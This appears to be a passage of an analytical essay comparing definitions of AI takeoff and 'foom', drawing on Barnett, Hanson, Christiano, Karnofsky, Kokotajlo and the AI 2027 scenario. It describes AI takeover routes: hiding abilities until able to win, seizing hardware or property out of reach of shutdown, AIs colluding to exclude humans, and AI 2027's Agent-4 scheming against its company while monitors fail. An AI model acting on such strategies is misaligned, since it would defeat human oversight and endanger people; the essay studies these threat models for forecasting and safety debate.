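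In the same thread, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Another commenter had cited an estimate that such a team would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The other commenter thought this set the bar too high, since a project could target a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world produces. The commenter added that it could also disrupt its opponents' ability to cooperate, as the Italian mafia did by running legitimate businesses while corrupting the police.

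Christiano was sceptical about theft, because it works only if the AI is better at stealing than everyone else is at preventing it, and taking things by force requires big investments in people and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it rob them without serious consequences. So a company could own most of the world's factories and still lose to governments with most of the military power. Forethought deliberately sets this possibility aside and considers only the economics.

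Barnett's test is victory in a conflict, which can give a different answer from tests of money or skill. Commenters' favourite example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Cortés and Pizarro had a negligible share of the world economy. Other commenters replied that the Spaniards also brought diseases, took rulers hostage and gained huge numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI would have local allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a human war. That is a fair point about how few invaders it can take to win, but it doesn't show that they could have counted on winning, which Barnett's test requires.

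They also discussed the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. One participant thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third said the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of supremacy or destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. Under Barnett's definition, taking such a gamble would not count as being much more powerful than everyone else, even if it succeeded.

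A decisive strategic advantage is close to Barnett's "much more powerful", but the term doesn't require speed or that humans be in charge, and it can apply to a country as well as an AI. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, also distinguishes domination from destruction. An AI that wiped out humanity and itself in one attack would have caused a catastrophe without ever having been able to rule. It would also fail Barnett's test, because an attack that destroys the AI is extremely risky for it.

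### Tools that need other tools

Barnett doubts that a small project could win such a conflict, because a decisive technology would need a chain of earlier tools, and intelligence only speeds up the trial and error behind each one. In his example, even the finished design of a 2023 microprocessor would be of little help to a lone inventor in 1950, because the inventor would also have to make the machines that print the circuits, and the machines that make those machines.

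Forethought's essay gives a similar example on a larger scale. If the United States suddenly cut off trade, it couldn't make more chips until it had rediscovered everything that ASML, the Dutch company that builds chip-printing machines, has learned. If one of the richest countries can't easily do without a single supplier, a project that is tiny on a global scale will find it much harder to do without all of them.

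Barnett concludes that an AI could not take over the world just because its developer used slightly better algorithms and spent ten, a hundred or even a thousand times more on training than human-level AI requires. The AI would have to be vastly better than humans at research, as humans are vastly better than chimpanzees, who can do almost no research.

The comparison with 1950 slightly understates the AI's advantages. The inventor can't buy parts from the future, but an AI project can buy everything available in its own time and would need to invent only the rest. Yudkowsky's AI does this when it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. But buying has drawbacks for a project that aims to outgrow its suppliers. The suppliers see its orders and can refuse them, and some of what they learn from filling them reaches the project's rivals.

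A reader of Barnett's argument objected that an AI only as smart as the smartest humans might be enough to start a chain of self-improvement if it ran substantially faster, or at human speed in many copies. Barnett replied that the question was whether widespread automation would transform the world before the first superintelligence arrived. He may be right, but his reply is about the order of events, and it leaves open whether the copies would outgrow the world economy if they came before widespread automation.

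Holden Karnofsky makes the strongest case that they would, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and that costs far more to train than to run. He puts the first such AI around 2036 and estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run still more copies.

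Several hundred million engineers in 1950 would surely have developed the modern microprocessor much sooner than one engineer. They would still have had to wait for mines, furnaces and experiments, because copying engineers doesn't produce the physical equipment they need. Karnofsky answers that the AIs could recruit human helpers, operate robots and secretly secure some property where nobody could shut them down. They might also not need to reach the top of Barnett's chain. Breaking into computer systems around the world and disabling other people's equipment would improve their relative power just as surely as inventing a better weapon, and would require far fewer new tools. Barnett's argument applies best to an AI that has to build new tools to win.

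It matters a great deal whose copies they are. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep each other in check. He replies that this won't help if the AIs have different goals from ours and coordinate against us, because all the AIs together would then be up against all the humans. He may be right about the danger, but most of the world's AI acting together is no longer a small project. If the other companies' AIs stay loyal to their owners, the project's hundreds of millions of copies face a civilization that also has hundreds of millions of AI copies.

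The underlying disagreement is about how much trial and error a very intelligent mind can skip. One participant in the discussion of a 2023 post, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, expected that knowing how to engineer almost anything out of atoms "just clicks" from a tiny amount of data if you reason well enough. Someone else asked where the AI would get the factories, which people would have to build for it. An economist at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The economist doubted it partly because observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That's hard to dispute as a general rule, but it leaves open how many observations a much better reasoner would need. Few people doubt that it would need fewer than we do, and Barnett's argument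 requires only that the number isn't close to zero.

### What restrains a strong organization

Hanson also points out that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter. Yet they remain largely under control, and none has destroyed the world. Small organizations often thrive without larger ones absorbing them by force.

Outsiders manage this through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving every action an organization takes or knowing its motives in detail. If a firm cheats people, its victims can sue and its customers can go elsewhere. Other firms may refuse to deal with it, and politicians may leave it out of their coalitions and pass laws against it. Its owners also have reason to keep it in line, since they could lose their investment and face liability. Hanson admits that these methods sometimes fail, and that wars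 and revolutions result, but he sees no general reason why they should stop working on organizations that use powerful AI.

He makes an exception for foom. A system stronger than the rest of the world combined might escape law and competition, because nobody could enforce a judgment against it. So the comparison with firms shows that a project faces many restraints while it is still small, but it doesn't rule out a project eventually outgrowing the world.

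*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that a large organization is somewhat superintelligent but expects AI to go much further. It imagines an AI more intelligent than a team of a hundred von Neumanns, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. Our success in managing groups of humans would tell us very little about managing such an AI. Hanson had argued that a foom requires the project to keep rivals from using its key innovation, and the AI to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligence could create its own super-productive economy from scratch, would find coordination easy, and would be only a small modification away from being an agent.

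The last of Hanson's requirements affects whether his 2017 story counts as a foom. In the story, a team and an AI work together. If the AI remains a tool under the team's orders, then a group of people has outgrown the world. That might be just as frightening, but it doesn't meet Barnett's condition that the winner be an AI agent or a collective of AIs.

In the comments, Hanson objected that the critic kept assuming the AI had already foomed. An AI is vastly smarter than all the others only after it has foomed, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He is right about that, and it would be easy to make the same mistake with Barnett's tool chain by assuming that the finished superintelligence invented the tools that were supposed to produce it.

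Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't require superintelligence. The commenter said developers had no good way to measure which of a model's abilities were dangerous, and nothing in their training systems would automatically stop a run that crossed a limit. Even if something did, managers might see a promising result and carry on. Hanson thought this underestimated firms, which track their revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers were leaving. The commenter replied that companies routinely ship buggy software, and that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to upset customers beforehand.

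Revenue gives little warning about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. It would give better warning about an AI that is merely unreliable, which is the kind of failure firms have practice with. Courts, customers and legislatures react even more slowly than the firm. They would have years to deal with a project that doubled its capability every year. If it doubled every week, they would have less than seven weeks to act as it grew from one per cent of the world's capability to half, and the small team that built it would be best placed to stop it.

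## An economy that grows very fast with no single AI in the lead

Hanson doubts that one small project could double every week while everyone else barely grows, but he thinks the whole world economy might double every few weeks. In *The Age of Em*, he expects brain emulations, or "ems", to make this possible by replacing humans in most jobs. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain closely enough to record its cells and connections, then run a model of it on a fast computer. The em's owner could train it for a job once and copy it a million times.

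He gets this figure from history. In his account, the world economy grew steadily within the foraging, farming and industrial ages, and sped up suddenly between them. According to his article in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), each change took less time than the economy had previously taken to double, and growth became over a hundred times faster. In an earlier passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimates that another such change would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, so an economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in a week to a month.

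These numbers don't quite match. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Doubling in a week would take a 780-fold speed-up. In Hanson's sketch of the path there, output would start to double annually within three years of a clear break from the old trend. In two more years it might grow a million-fold, which works out to one doubling about every five weeks.

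Two past transitions are not much to extrapolate from. Ems also look less likely to come first than they did in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, but the growth figures don't depend on them. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson allows for more alien kinds of AI and expects a transition of about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

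### Why the leader stays close to the pack

Hanson explains most fully how this economy would start in his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In his scenario, dozens of groups try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces a sane, cooperative emulation, though it is very expensive to run. The news attracts enormous investment. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

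The leader then works to make its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small improvements, and starts selling it when the cost falls well below the wages of some profession. Regulators and customers may need months or years to accept the product. Meanwhile, information leaks, and the first group to emulate a brain may not be the first to do it cheaply.

Hanson grants that the winner might make trillions, and that a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He attributes the vast leads of the past, such as that of humans over chimpanzees, to the difficulty of passing innovations between the two groups. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions. Farmers' leads were far smaller because farmers could copy their neighbours.

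A year's lead creates a much larger gap in size when growth is fast. Suppose all firms follow the same growth path, but one is a year ahead. If output doubles every fifteen years, that firm is about 5% larger than each rival. If output doubles every month, it is 4,096 (2^12) times as large as each rival, and about two hundred times as large as twenty such rivals combined.

This doesn't happen in Hanson's story because the year's lead opens up before fast growth begins, while emulations are still too expensive to sell. But the lead then has to shrink from months to days as growth speeds up. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, pointed out that organizations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. When the economy doubles every month, keeping whatever drives the growth secret for six months could give a 64-fold advantage. The rivals' engineers would be fast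 emulations too, so they might work out the secret sooner. For Hanson to be right, the time rivals need to catch up must shrink roughly in step with the economy's doubling time.

Shulman also described how ems could produce a foom. In his scenario, the leading group scans a few capable people who share an ideology, makes millions of copies, and buys much of the world's hardware to run them. A government could do the same with people chosen for their loyalty, and restore the copies from old backups if their values drifted. Hanson replied that firms would choose people for their earning power, and that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. The copies might count as one agent in Barnett's sense if Shulman is right about their unity, but they are only a very large workforce if Hanson is right.

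In Hanson's version, output doubles every month, so it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. That is far faster than many takeoffs people call fast, including Yudkowsky's two-year story if a few years of ordinary growth follow it. But if four hundred firms all grow 4,000-fold, none has gained on the others, so this growth is not a foom.

### What different people mean by speed

Many people would call Hanson's forecast a slow takeoff. In 2020 Barnett tried to clear up confusion about what people mean by "slow" and "fast" with *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a list of about a dozen definitions. He put Hanson's view under "slow", in quotation marks, and added that Hanson never expected AI progress to be slow. In the same list he treated foom as another name for hard takeoff, in which a single intelligence quickly becomes too competent for the world to control, and he didn't yet require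 that humans be in charge.

**Clock time.** Bostrom measures the time it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He uses this measure because decades would give governments time to react and engineers time to test each stage before building the next. It is hard to decide when to start and stop the clock, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Other critics would rather compare the time available with the work needed to make the systems safe.

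Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He cares about what the world looks like just before superintelligence. He argues that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as much impact, so by the time anyone has the powerful version, weaker ones will already have transformed the world. If he is wrong, somebody could gain a decisive lead in a world that still looks fairly ordinary. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

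His test is easier to pass than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case where AI can do anything a human worker can, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total nearly doubled over those four years. A little ordinary growth is enough to complete that doubling before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow.

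More generally, if AI output multiplies by *r* each year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches

1 ÷ (r − 2)

of human output. With r = 3 this is 100%, and with r = 10 it is only 12.5%. In the second case the economy has barely grown before it starts to explode, so Christiano would call the takeoff fast. The dividing line is a little above a tripling each year, and it has nothing to do with how many firms own the AI.

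**Breaks from trend.** Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for advances that push some measure of progress well above what people would have predicted from its past. She measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test usually rises by two points a year and one new system adds ten, the jump is worth five years. Barnett, conversely, called a takeoff "continuous" if it stays roughly in line with past trends. The distinction matters because it affects how much warning people get, and safety plans that assume steady progress could fail if progress suddenly jumps. One problem Barnett saw is that the size of a jump depends on which period one treats as normal, since anyone extrapolating from the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s.

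Barnett's "quickly" condition has much the same purpose as Bostrom's use of calendar time, but it refers directly to response time, which calendar time was supposed to indicate.

Researcher Tobias Baumann would measure takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises, because AI will probably pass humans at different tasks at different times and there may be no single moment when it becomes "human-level". He would also allow for a measure of time that runs faster when the economy or politics changes faster. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, measures the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts his estimate at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

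### The same events through four measures

Two invented histories show how far the measures can disagree.

In the *hidden project*, one company builds an AI about as capable as a skilled professional and keeps its best version secret. Three years later, that AI far exceeds humanity's combined intellectual ability and could easily defeat the rest of the world. Nobody outside the company notices in time. The best score on a standard test has kept rising by ten points a year, as it had for a decade, but only because of this company. Its rivals have fallen behind and sell weaker AI, which doubles world output over four years. The first one-year doubling comes later. Humans still run the governments and most of the firms when the company's AI pulls ahead.

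In the *crowded field* scenario, a university publishes a training method that brings AI to the level of a skilled professional. Four hundred firms adopt it within weeks, and the best test score, which had been rising by ten points a year, jumps by eighty. AI output starts at 1% of human output and grows tenfold each year. No firm ever controls more than 2% of the world's AI. After three years, the best systems far exceed humanity's combined intellectual ability, and many firms have them.

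If human output stays at 100, world output in the crowded field starts at 101 and reaches 110 after one year, 200 after two and 1,100 after three. The first one-year doubling starts about five weeks into the second year, when output is 112.5. Output grew by only about 12% over the four years before that.

| Measure | Hidden project | Crowded field |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: time from human level to far beyond it | Moderate (three years) | Moderate (three years) |
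| Christiano: a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Slow | Fast |
| Grace: size of the jump on the test | None | Eight years of progress |
| Barnett: can others notice one agent's growth and stop it? | Quick (they can't) | Not quick (nobody pulls ahead) |
| Foom in Barnett's 2023 sense | Yes | No |

Bostrom's timing measure doesn't distinguish the two histories. Christiano's and Grace's measures do, but they make the crowded field look like the dangerous, sudden case and the hidden project look gradual. Grace's figure would also depend on what is being measured. Measured by world output, the crowded field's third year contains about 37 years of growth at the old pace of one doubling every fifteen years.

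Christiano could fairly object that the hidden project is unlikely. If weaker AI is valuable enough to double world output, many firms have the money and reason to build something better, and a three-year secret lead is hard to maintain. His growth test is therefore some evidence about concentration, but it is indirect, and a single company with good security could make it misleading.

### When "slow" means sooner

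Christiano's use of "slow" can also mislead people about timing. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong user called Raemon complains that most people take the word to mean a later date or a longer wait. Christiano means a smooth curve, which may well reach superintelligence sooner because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on. In a sharp takeoff, developers don't make serious use of AI in their own research until near the end. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do.

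Suppose a research programme still needs 120 months of work at today's speed. If AI tools double the researchers' speed after a year and double it again every year after that, the researchers do 12 months of that work in the first year, 24 in the second and 48 in the third, and finish about four and a half months into the fourth. If the tools are useless until 96 months of the work is done and then make everything a hundred times faster, the researchers need eight years and about a week. Progress is much faster at the end in the second case, but the programme finishes more than four years later.

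Christiano similarly says that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. He told Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that the disagreement is partly about when superintelligence becomes reachable. People who expect slow takeoffs usually also expect AI's big effects to come later, counting from today. Raemon's point holds if both sides agree on how much work remains, but they generally don't.

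### A takeover that growth figures miss

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a deeper objection to using output. He cares about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, which he thinks will probably happen before the world economy speeds up. More capable AI would cause both, but after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, firms have to design products, build factories and win customers from established competitors. An AI might win a political struggle or a war in less time.

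Firms won't replace ordinary workers with an AI that costs a million dollars a day, but a political faction might pay that for an adviser that made it unbeatable. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI neutralizes its opponents while it is still too expensive to transform the economy. World output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though the decisive events came before most of the growth.

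Kokotajlo also gives a historical example of a takeover that came before fast growth. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output didn't really take off until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population growth had risen from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, when the world's population grew by 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example, but still thought a takeover could come first. European conquest took centuries and involved many rival powers, so it is a better example of that order of events than of a foom.

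Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until the world ends abruptly. He thinks regulators will hold back products such as self-driving cars, and that an AI planning a takeover has reason to hide its abilities until it can win. If he is right, steady growth is not evidence that we are safe. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as fast only if people or AIs were still producing output after the takeover.

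Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff's speed by conditions before the point of no return. He would call it slower to the extent that there are smaller failures to learn from, AI systems are varied, alarm is widespread, there are several leading projects and the world has already become strange. This definition is closer to Barnett's concern than any growth rate, but it also mixes the speed of a takeoff with how widely power is spread.

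### Many AIs and one legal order

Barnett's definition rules out a nonlocal foom, in which AIs as a group outgrow humanity but no single AI outgrows the rest. Such an event might still be just as bad for people as a local foom. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that unless AIs have an innate concern for humans, they will see us as slow, defenceless and useless. He argued that agreeing to cut us out would then be a "trivial coordination problem" and would greatly benefit all of them.

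Hanson disagreed about the coordination. He thought selfish agents would need more policing in small groups, where people now rely partly on inherited habits of cooperation, but could cooperate on a large scale as well as we do, through institutions such as law. He argued that AIs would therefore want to protect the institutions that keep the peace among them, and that exterminating humans while leaving those institutions intact would be difficult. He also questioned the assumption that an AI would be completely selfish unless its makers specifically designed it to be friendly.

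Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that owners have an incentive not to take each other's property, because if taking it becomes normal, every owner has to worry about being next. Hanson has compared humans in such a world to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect the law.

Fast growth somewhat supports Hanson's side, for a reason neither of them mentioned. Suppose humans own half of everything and the economy doubles every month. The AIs could double their wealth either by taking our half or by waiting a month. If taking it started a conflict that set the economy back by more than a month, they would lose more than they gained. But growth can't continue at that rate for long, and once it stops, taking our half would give the AIs a lasting gain that they couldn't get by waiting.

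The more serious problem is that a legal order can protect its members well while excluding others. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that animals have no legal rights except those our values lead us to give them. No farmer worries that the slaughter of his neighbour's pigs threatens his own title to land. Similarly, European empires kept conquering other peoples while fighting each other. Humans would be a very clear category to exclude, and AIs could probably agree that taking from us set no precedent for taking from each other.

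Hanson's argument works better if human and AI property are thoroughly mixed. If people own shares in the AIs' firms, lend them money and own the land under their data centres, nobody can confiscate human assets without disrupting many contracts between AIs. That would protect us as long as the mixing lasted. Shulman doubted it would last, because a stronger group's usual selfish reasons for sparing a weaker one are the chance to trade with it or tax it, and those reasons disappear when the weaker group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping it alive.

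Current law doesn't give AIs a stake in any shared order. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal game theory to argue that humans and AIs are therefore likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to a damaging conflict. They propose giving AIs some of the private-law rights that corporations already have, including owning property and making contracts. If they are right, the legal order Hanson relies on needs deliberate changes before AIs have reason to defend it.

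The single-agent clause excludes all of this from foom, however the argument turns out. AIs that joined forces against humans might become one agent for that purpose, but in Hanson's economy they would already be doing most of the work by then, so humans might no longer be mostly in charge, as foom requires. Someone who thinks foom is very unlikely can therefore still think that AI will probably push humanity aside. The clause matters in practice because a government can try to prevent a foom by watching a few leading projects. If many projects were close together, a government could inspect them all and still have to settle what humans would own and who would enforce their claims.

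## A leading AI company whose models do its research

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. If one of them automated its research a few months before the others, its lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Unlike Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program, the leading company would be large and closely watched, and its rivals would be trying to automate their research too.

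### A two-month lead, measured in research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells this story month by month. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models to be especially good at AI research, and its competitors start three to nine months behind. The scenario tracks OpenBrain's pace with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time the company spends waiting for experiments.

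| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | State of OpenBrain's research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 writes code under careful management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 codes better than any human |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most human researchers can't usefully contribute |
| August 2027 | 25 | AIs dominate the research |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

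These multipliers are small for the size of the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirtyfold. Research goes only four times faster, because coding is only part of it and extra programmers bring diminishing returns. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a research multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

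OpenBrain's main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company that gets Agent-2 when spies steal it in February 2027. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. A two-month lead represents more research as the multiplier rises. In early 2026, two months of OpenBrain's work is worth three months of ordinary progress on algorithms. If the multiplier rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, the two months to August 2027 are worth about three years of ordinary progress, and the two months to September about five.

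A gap like that can close again. In an example from *AI 2027*, ordinary research would hit hard limits after another five to ten years, so a company with a multiplier of 100 would hit them in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then be stuck while a rival two months behind caught up. To outgrow everyone else for good, the leader would have to turn its advantage into power within those two months, or use it to stop the rival.

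The dates in AI 2027 were tentative. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, but their median estimates were later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true.

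### When OpenBrain's AI meets each condition

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. An employee leaks a memo about this to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. This is the "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The table applies Barnett's conditions at four dates in this scenario.

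| Date | Is it one agent? | Are others unable to respond in time? | Could it beat everyone else at little risk? | Are humans mostly in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| December 2027 | Yes | Not quite | No | Yes |
| Mid-2028 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | On paper |
| Late 2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No date clearly meets every condition. The first is the easiest to meet. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't care whether they keep running, but the 300,000 copies together try to preserve themselves and expand their influence. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory bank and behave almost like one mind.

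In October, the committee's members know that OpenBrain's AI is improving extremely fast and may be disloyal. They could go back to an older model, but they vote to carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind. Because they could have stopped the AI and chose not to, it isn't yet fooming in Barnett's sense, however fast it improves. According to *AI 2027*, December is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

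Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup that December, but it doesn't try because humans could probably still "pull the plug". In 2028 it is far more capable than any person, but DeepCent has a superhuman AI too, and the two AIs make a deal to avoid a fight. In 2029 they replace themselves with a joint successor that has no rival, and by the end of that year people realize they are obsolete.

The case for calling this a foom is strongest in mid-2028. Officials still have to approve Agent-5's major decisions, though they almost always do, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work. If Agent-5 could have safely beaten DeepCent's AI and everyone else, and if a formal power of approval counts as being mostly in charge, then it has foomed by this date. A stricter reading of either condition rules it out. Barnett's exclusion of earlier automation doesn't apply here, because the AI that makes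 people obsolete is the superintelligence itself.

*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers. They build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which the scenario describes as a small group with power over the fate of humanity. This isn't a foom in Barnett's sense either, because the committee comes out on top and the superintelligence is its tool.

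### Whether months are enough

People who expect gradual progress often doubt that any one project could get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo tried to answer them in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), years before he worked on *AI 2027*. As he paraphrases their view, trade and theft keep rivals close, much as Hanson expects, and coalitions form to counterbalance the leader.

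Kokotajlo accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument and imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought one project might then have a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. A lead of 0.3 years at 100 times the old pace, or 3 years at 10 times, equals 30 years of technological change at the old pace. He argued that nations have historically dominated others with leads of that size. The leader could also keep its lead by hoarding its own innovations while still using everyone else's.

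The argument depends on how fast secrets spread. Kokotajlo conceded that it fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more, because a discovery that once took thirty years to reach a rival would then take three years or less. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays close by stealing a model, then falls from two months behind to three after the American government catches the last spy at OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument deserves only modest weight. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and recommended leaving the post out of a review of that year's work. The point about measuring leads in progress instead of months doesn't depend on the historical cases, but it can't establish how long a lead will last.

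### Returns to research

For a small lead to keep growing, AI research has to speed up as AI improves. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software could cause this without new computers. They assume AI can already do every task in AI research, and think its copies would soon do as much work as millions of top researchers.

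Adding researchers speeds up discovery, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate these two effects with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two of it. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If each later doubling is shorter by the same proportion, the number of AIs in this example becomes infinite after eight months.

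They summarize the returns to research in a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software has doubled when the same computers produce twice as much useful thinking. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and if *r* is 3, it takes 37% less time.

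A rival's position also depends on *r*. The table shows a leader whose first doubling takes one month and a rival that starts on the same path two months later. We assume that *r* stays constant and that nothing leaks between them.

| *r* | Time for the leader's software to improve 10,000-fold | Leader's software compared with the rival's by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 years | 3% better |
| 1 | 13 months | 4 times better |
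| 1.2 | 7.2 months | about 66 times better |
| 1.4 | 5.2 months | about 530 times better |

The leader in *AI 2027* has about 20% of the world's AI computing power. If everyone else is two months behind, a fourfold software advantage lets it do as much AI thinking as the rest of the world combined, which has the other 80%. A 66-fold advantage lets it do more than sixteen times as much. A company with a fifth of the hardware therefore starts much closer to outgrowing everyone else than Hanson's small project does, though doing more AI thinking than the rest of the world isn't the same as winning a war against it.

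Even on a slow path, with *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year of present progress from all sources. But a rival two months behind gradually catches up. To foom through software alone, the leader needs either *r* well above 1 or some way to hold its rivals back.

Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, mainly because of work by Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimization method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates use the number of researchers as a stand-in for the amount of research. The image recognition estimate also concerns the computing power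 needed to train a system, while the example with the papers concerns the computing power needed to run one.

The estimates also come from years in which researchers kept getting bigger computers, so some of the progress attributed to research may depend on hardware. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of computing power would limit how many experiments AIs can run at once, and that training each new generation could take months. They think better algorithms would partly solve both problems by reducing the computing power that experiments and training need. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain because of weak data and badly specified models. It proposes targeted experiments to settle the matter. One commenter would prefer to study whether AI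 can learn from little data and keep learning on the job, since AI without these abilities may never automate the research.

### Ten thousand times in a year

Barnett counts a jump as big enough if the effective compute of the largest training run grows more than 10,000-fold within a year. Effective compute multiplies gains in hardware by gains in algorithms, so a tenfold gain in each counts as a hundredfold gain.

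Ordinary progress is already a sizable fraction of that. The computing power behind the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms run from threefold to sixtyfold. Together these give

5 × 3 = 15 times a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude

5 × 60 = 300 times a year, or 2.5 orders of magnitude

At these rates, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in 1.6 to 3.4 years. To meet Barnett's test, AI would therefore have to advance as much in one year as it now does in about two or three.

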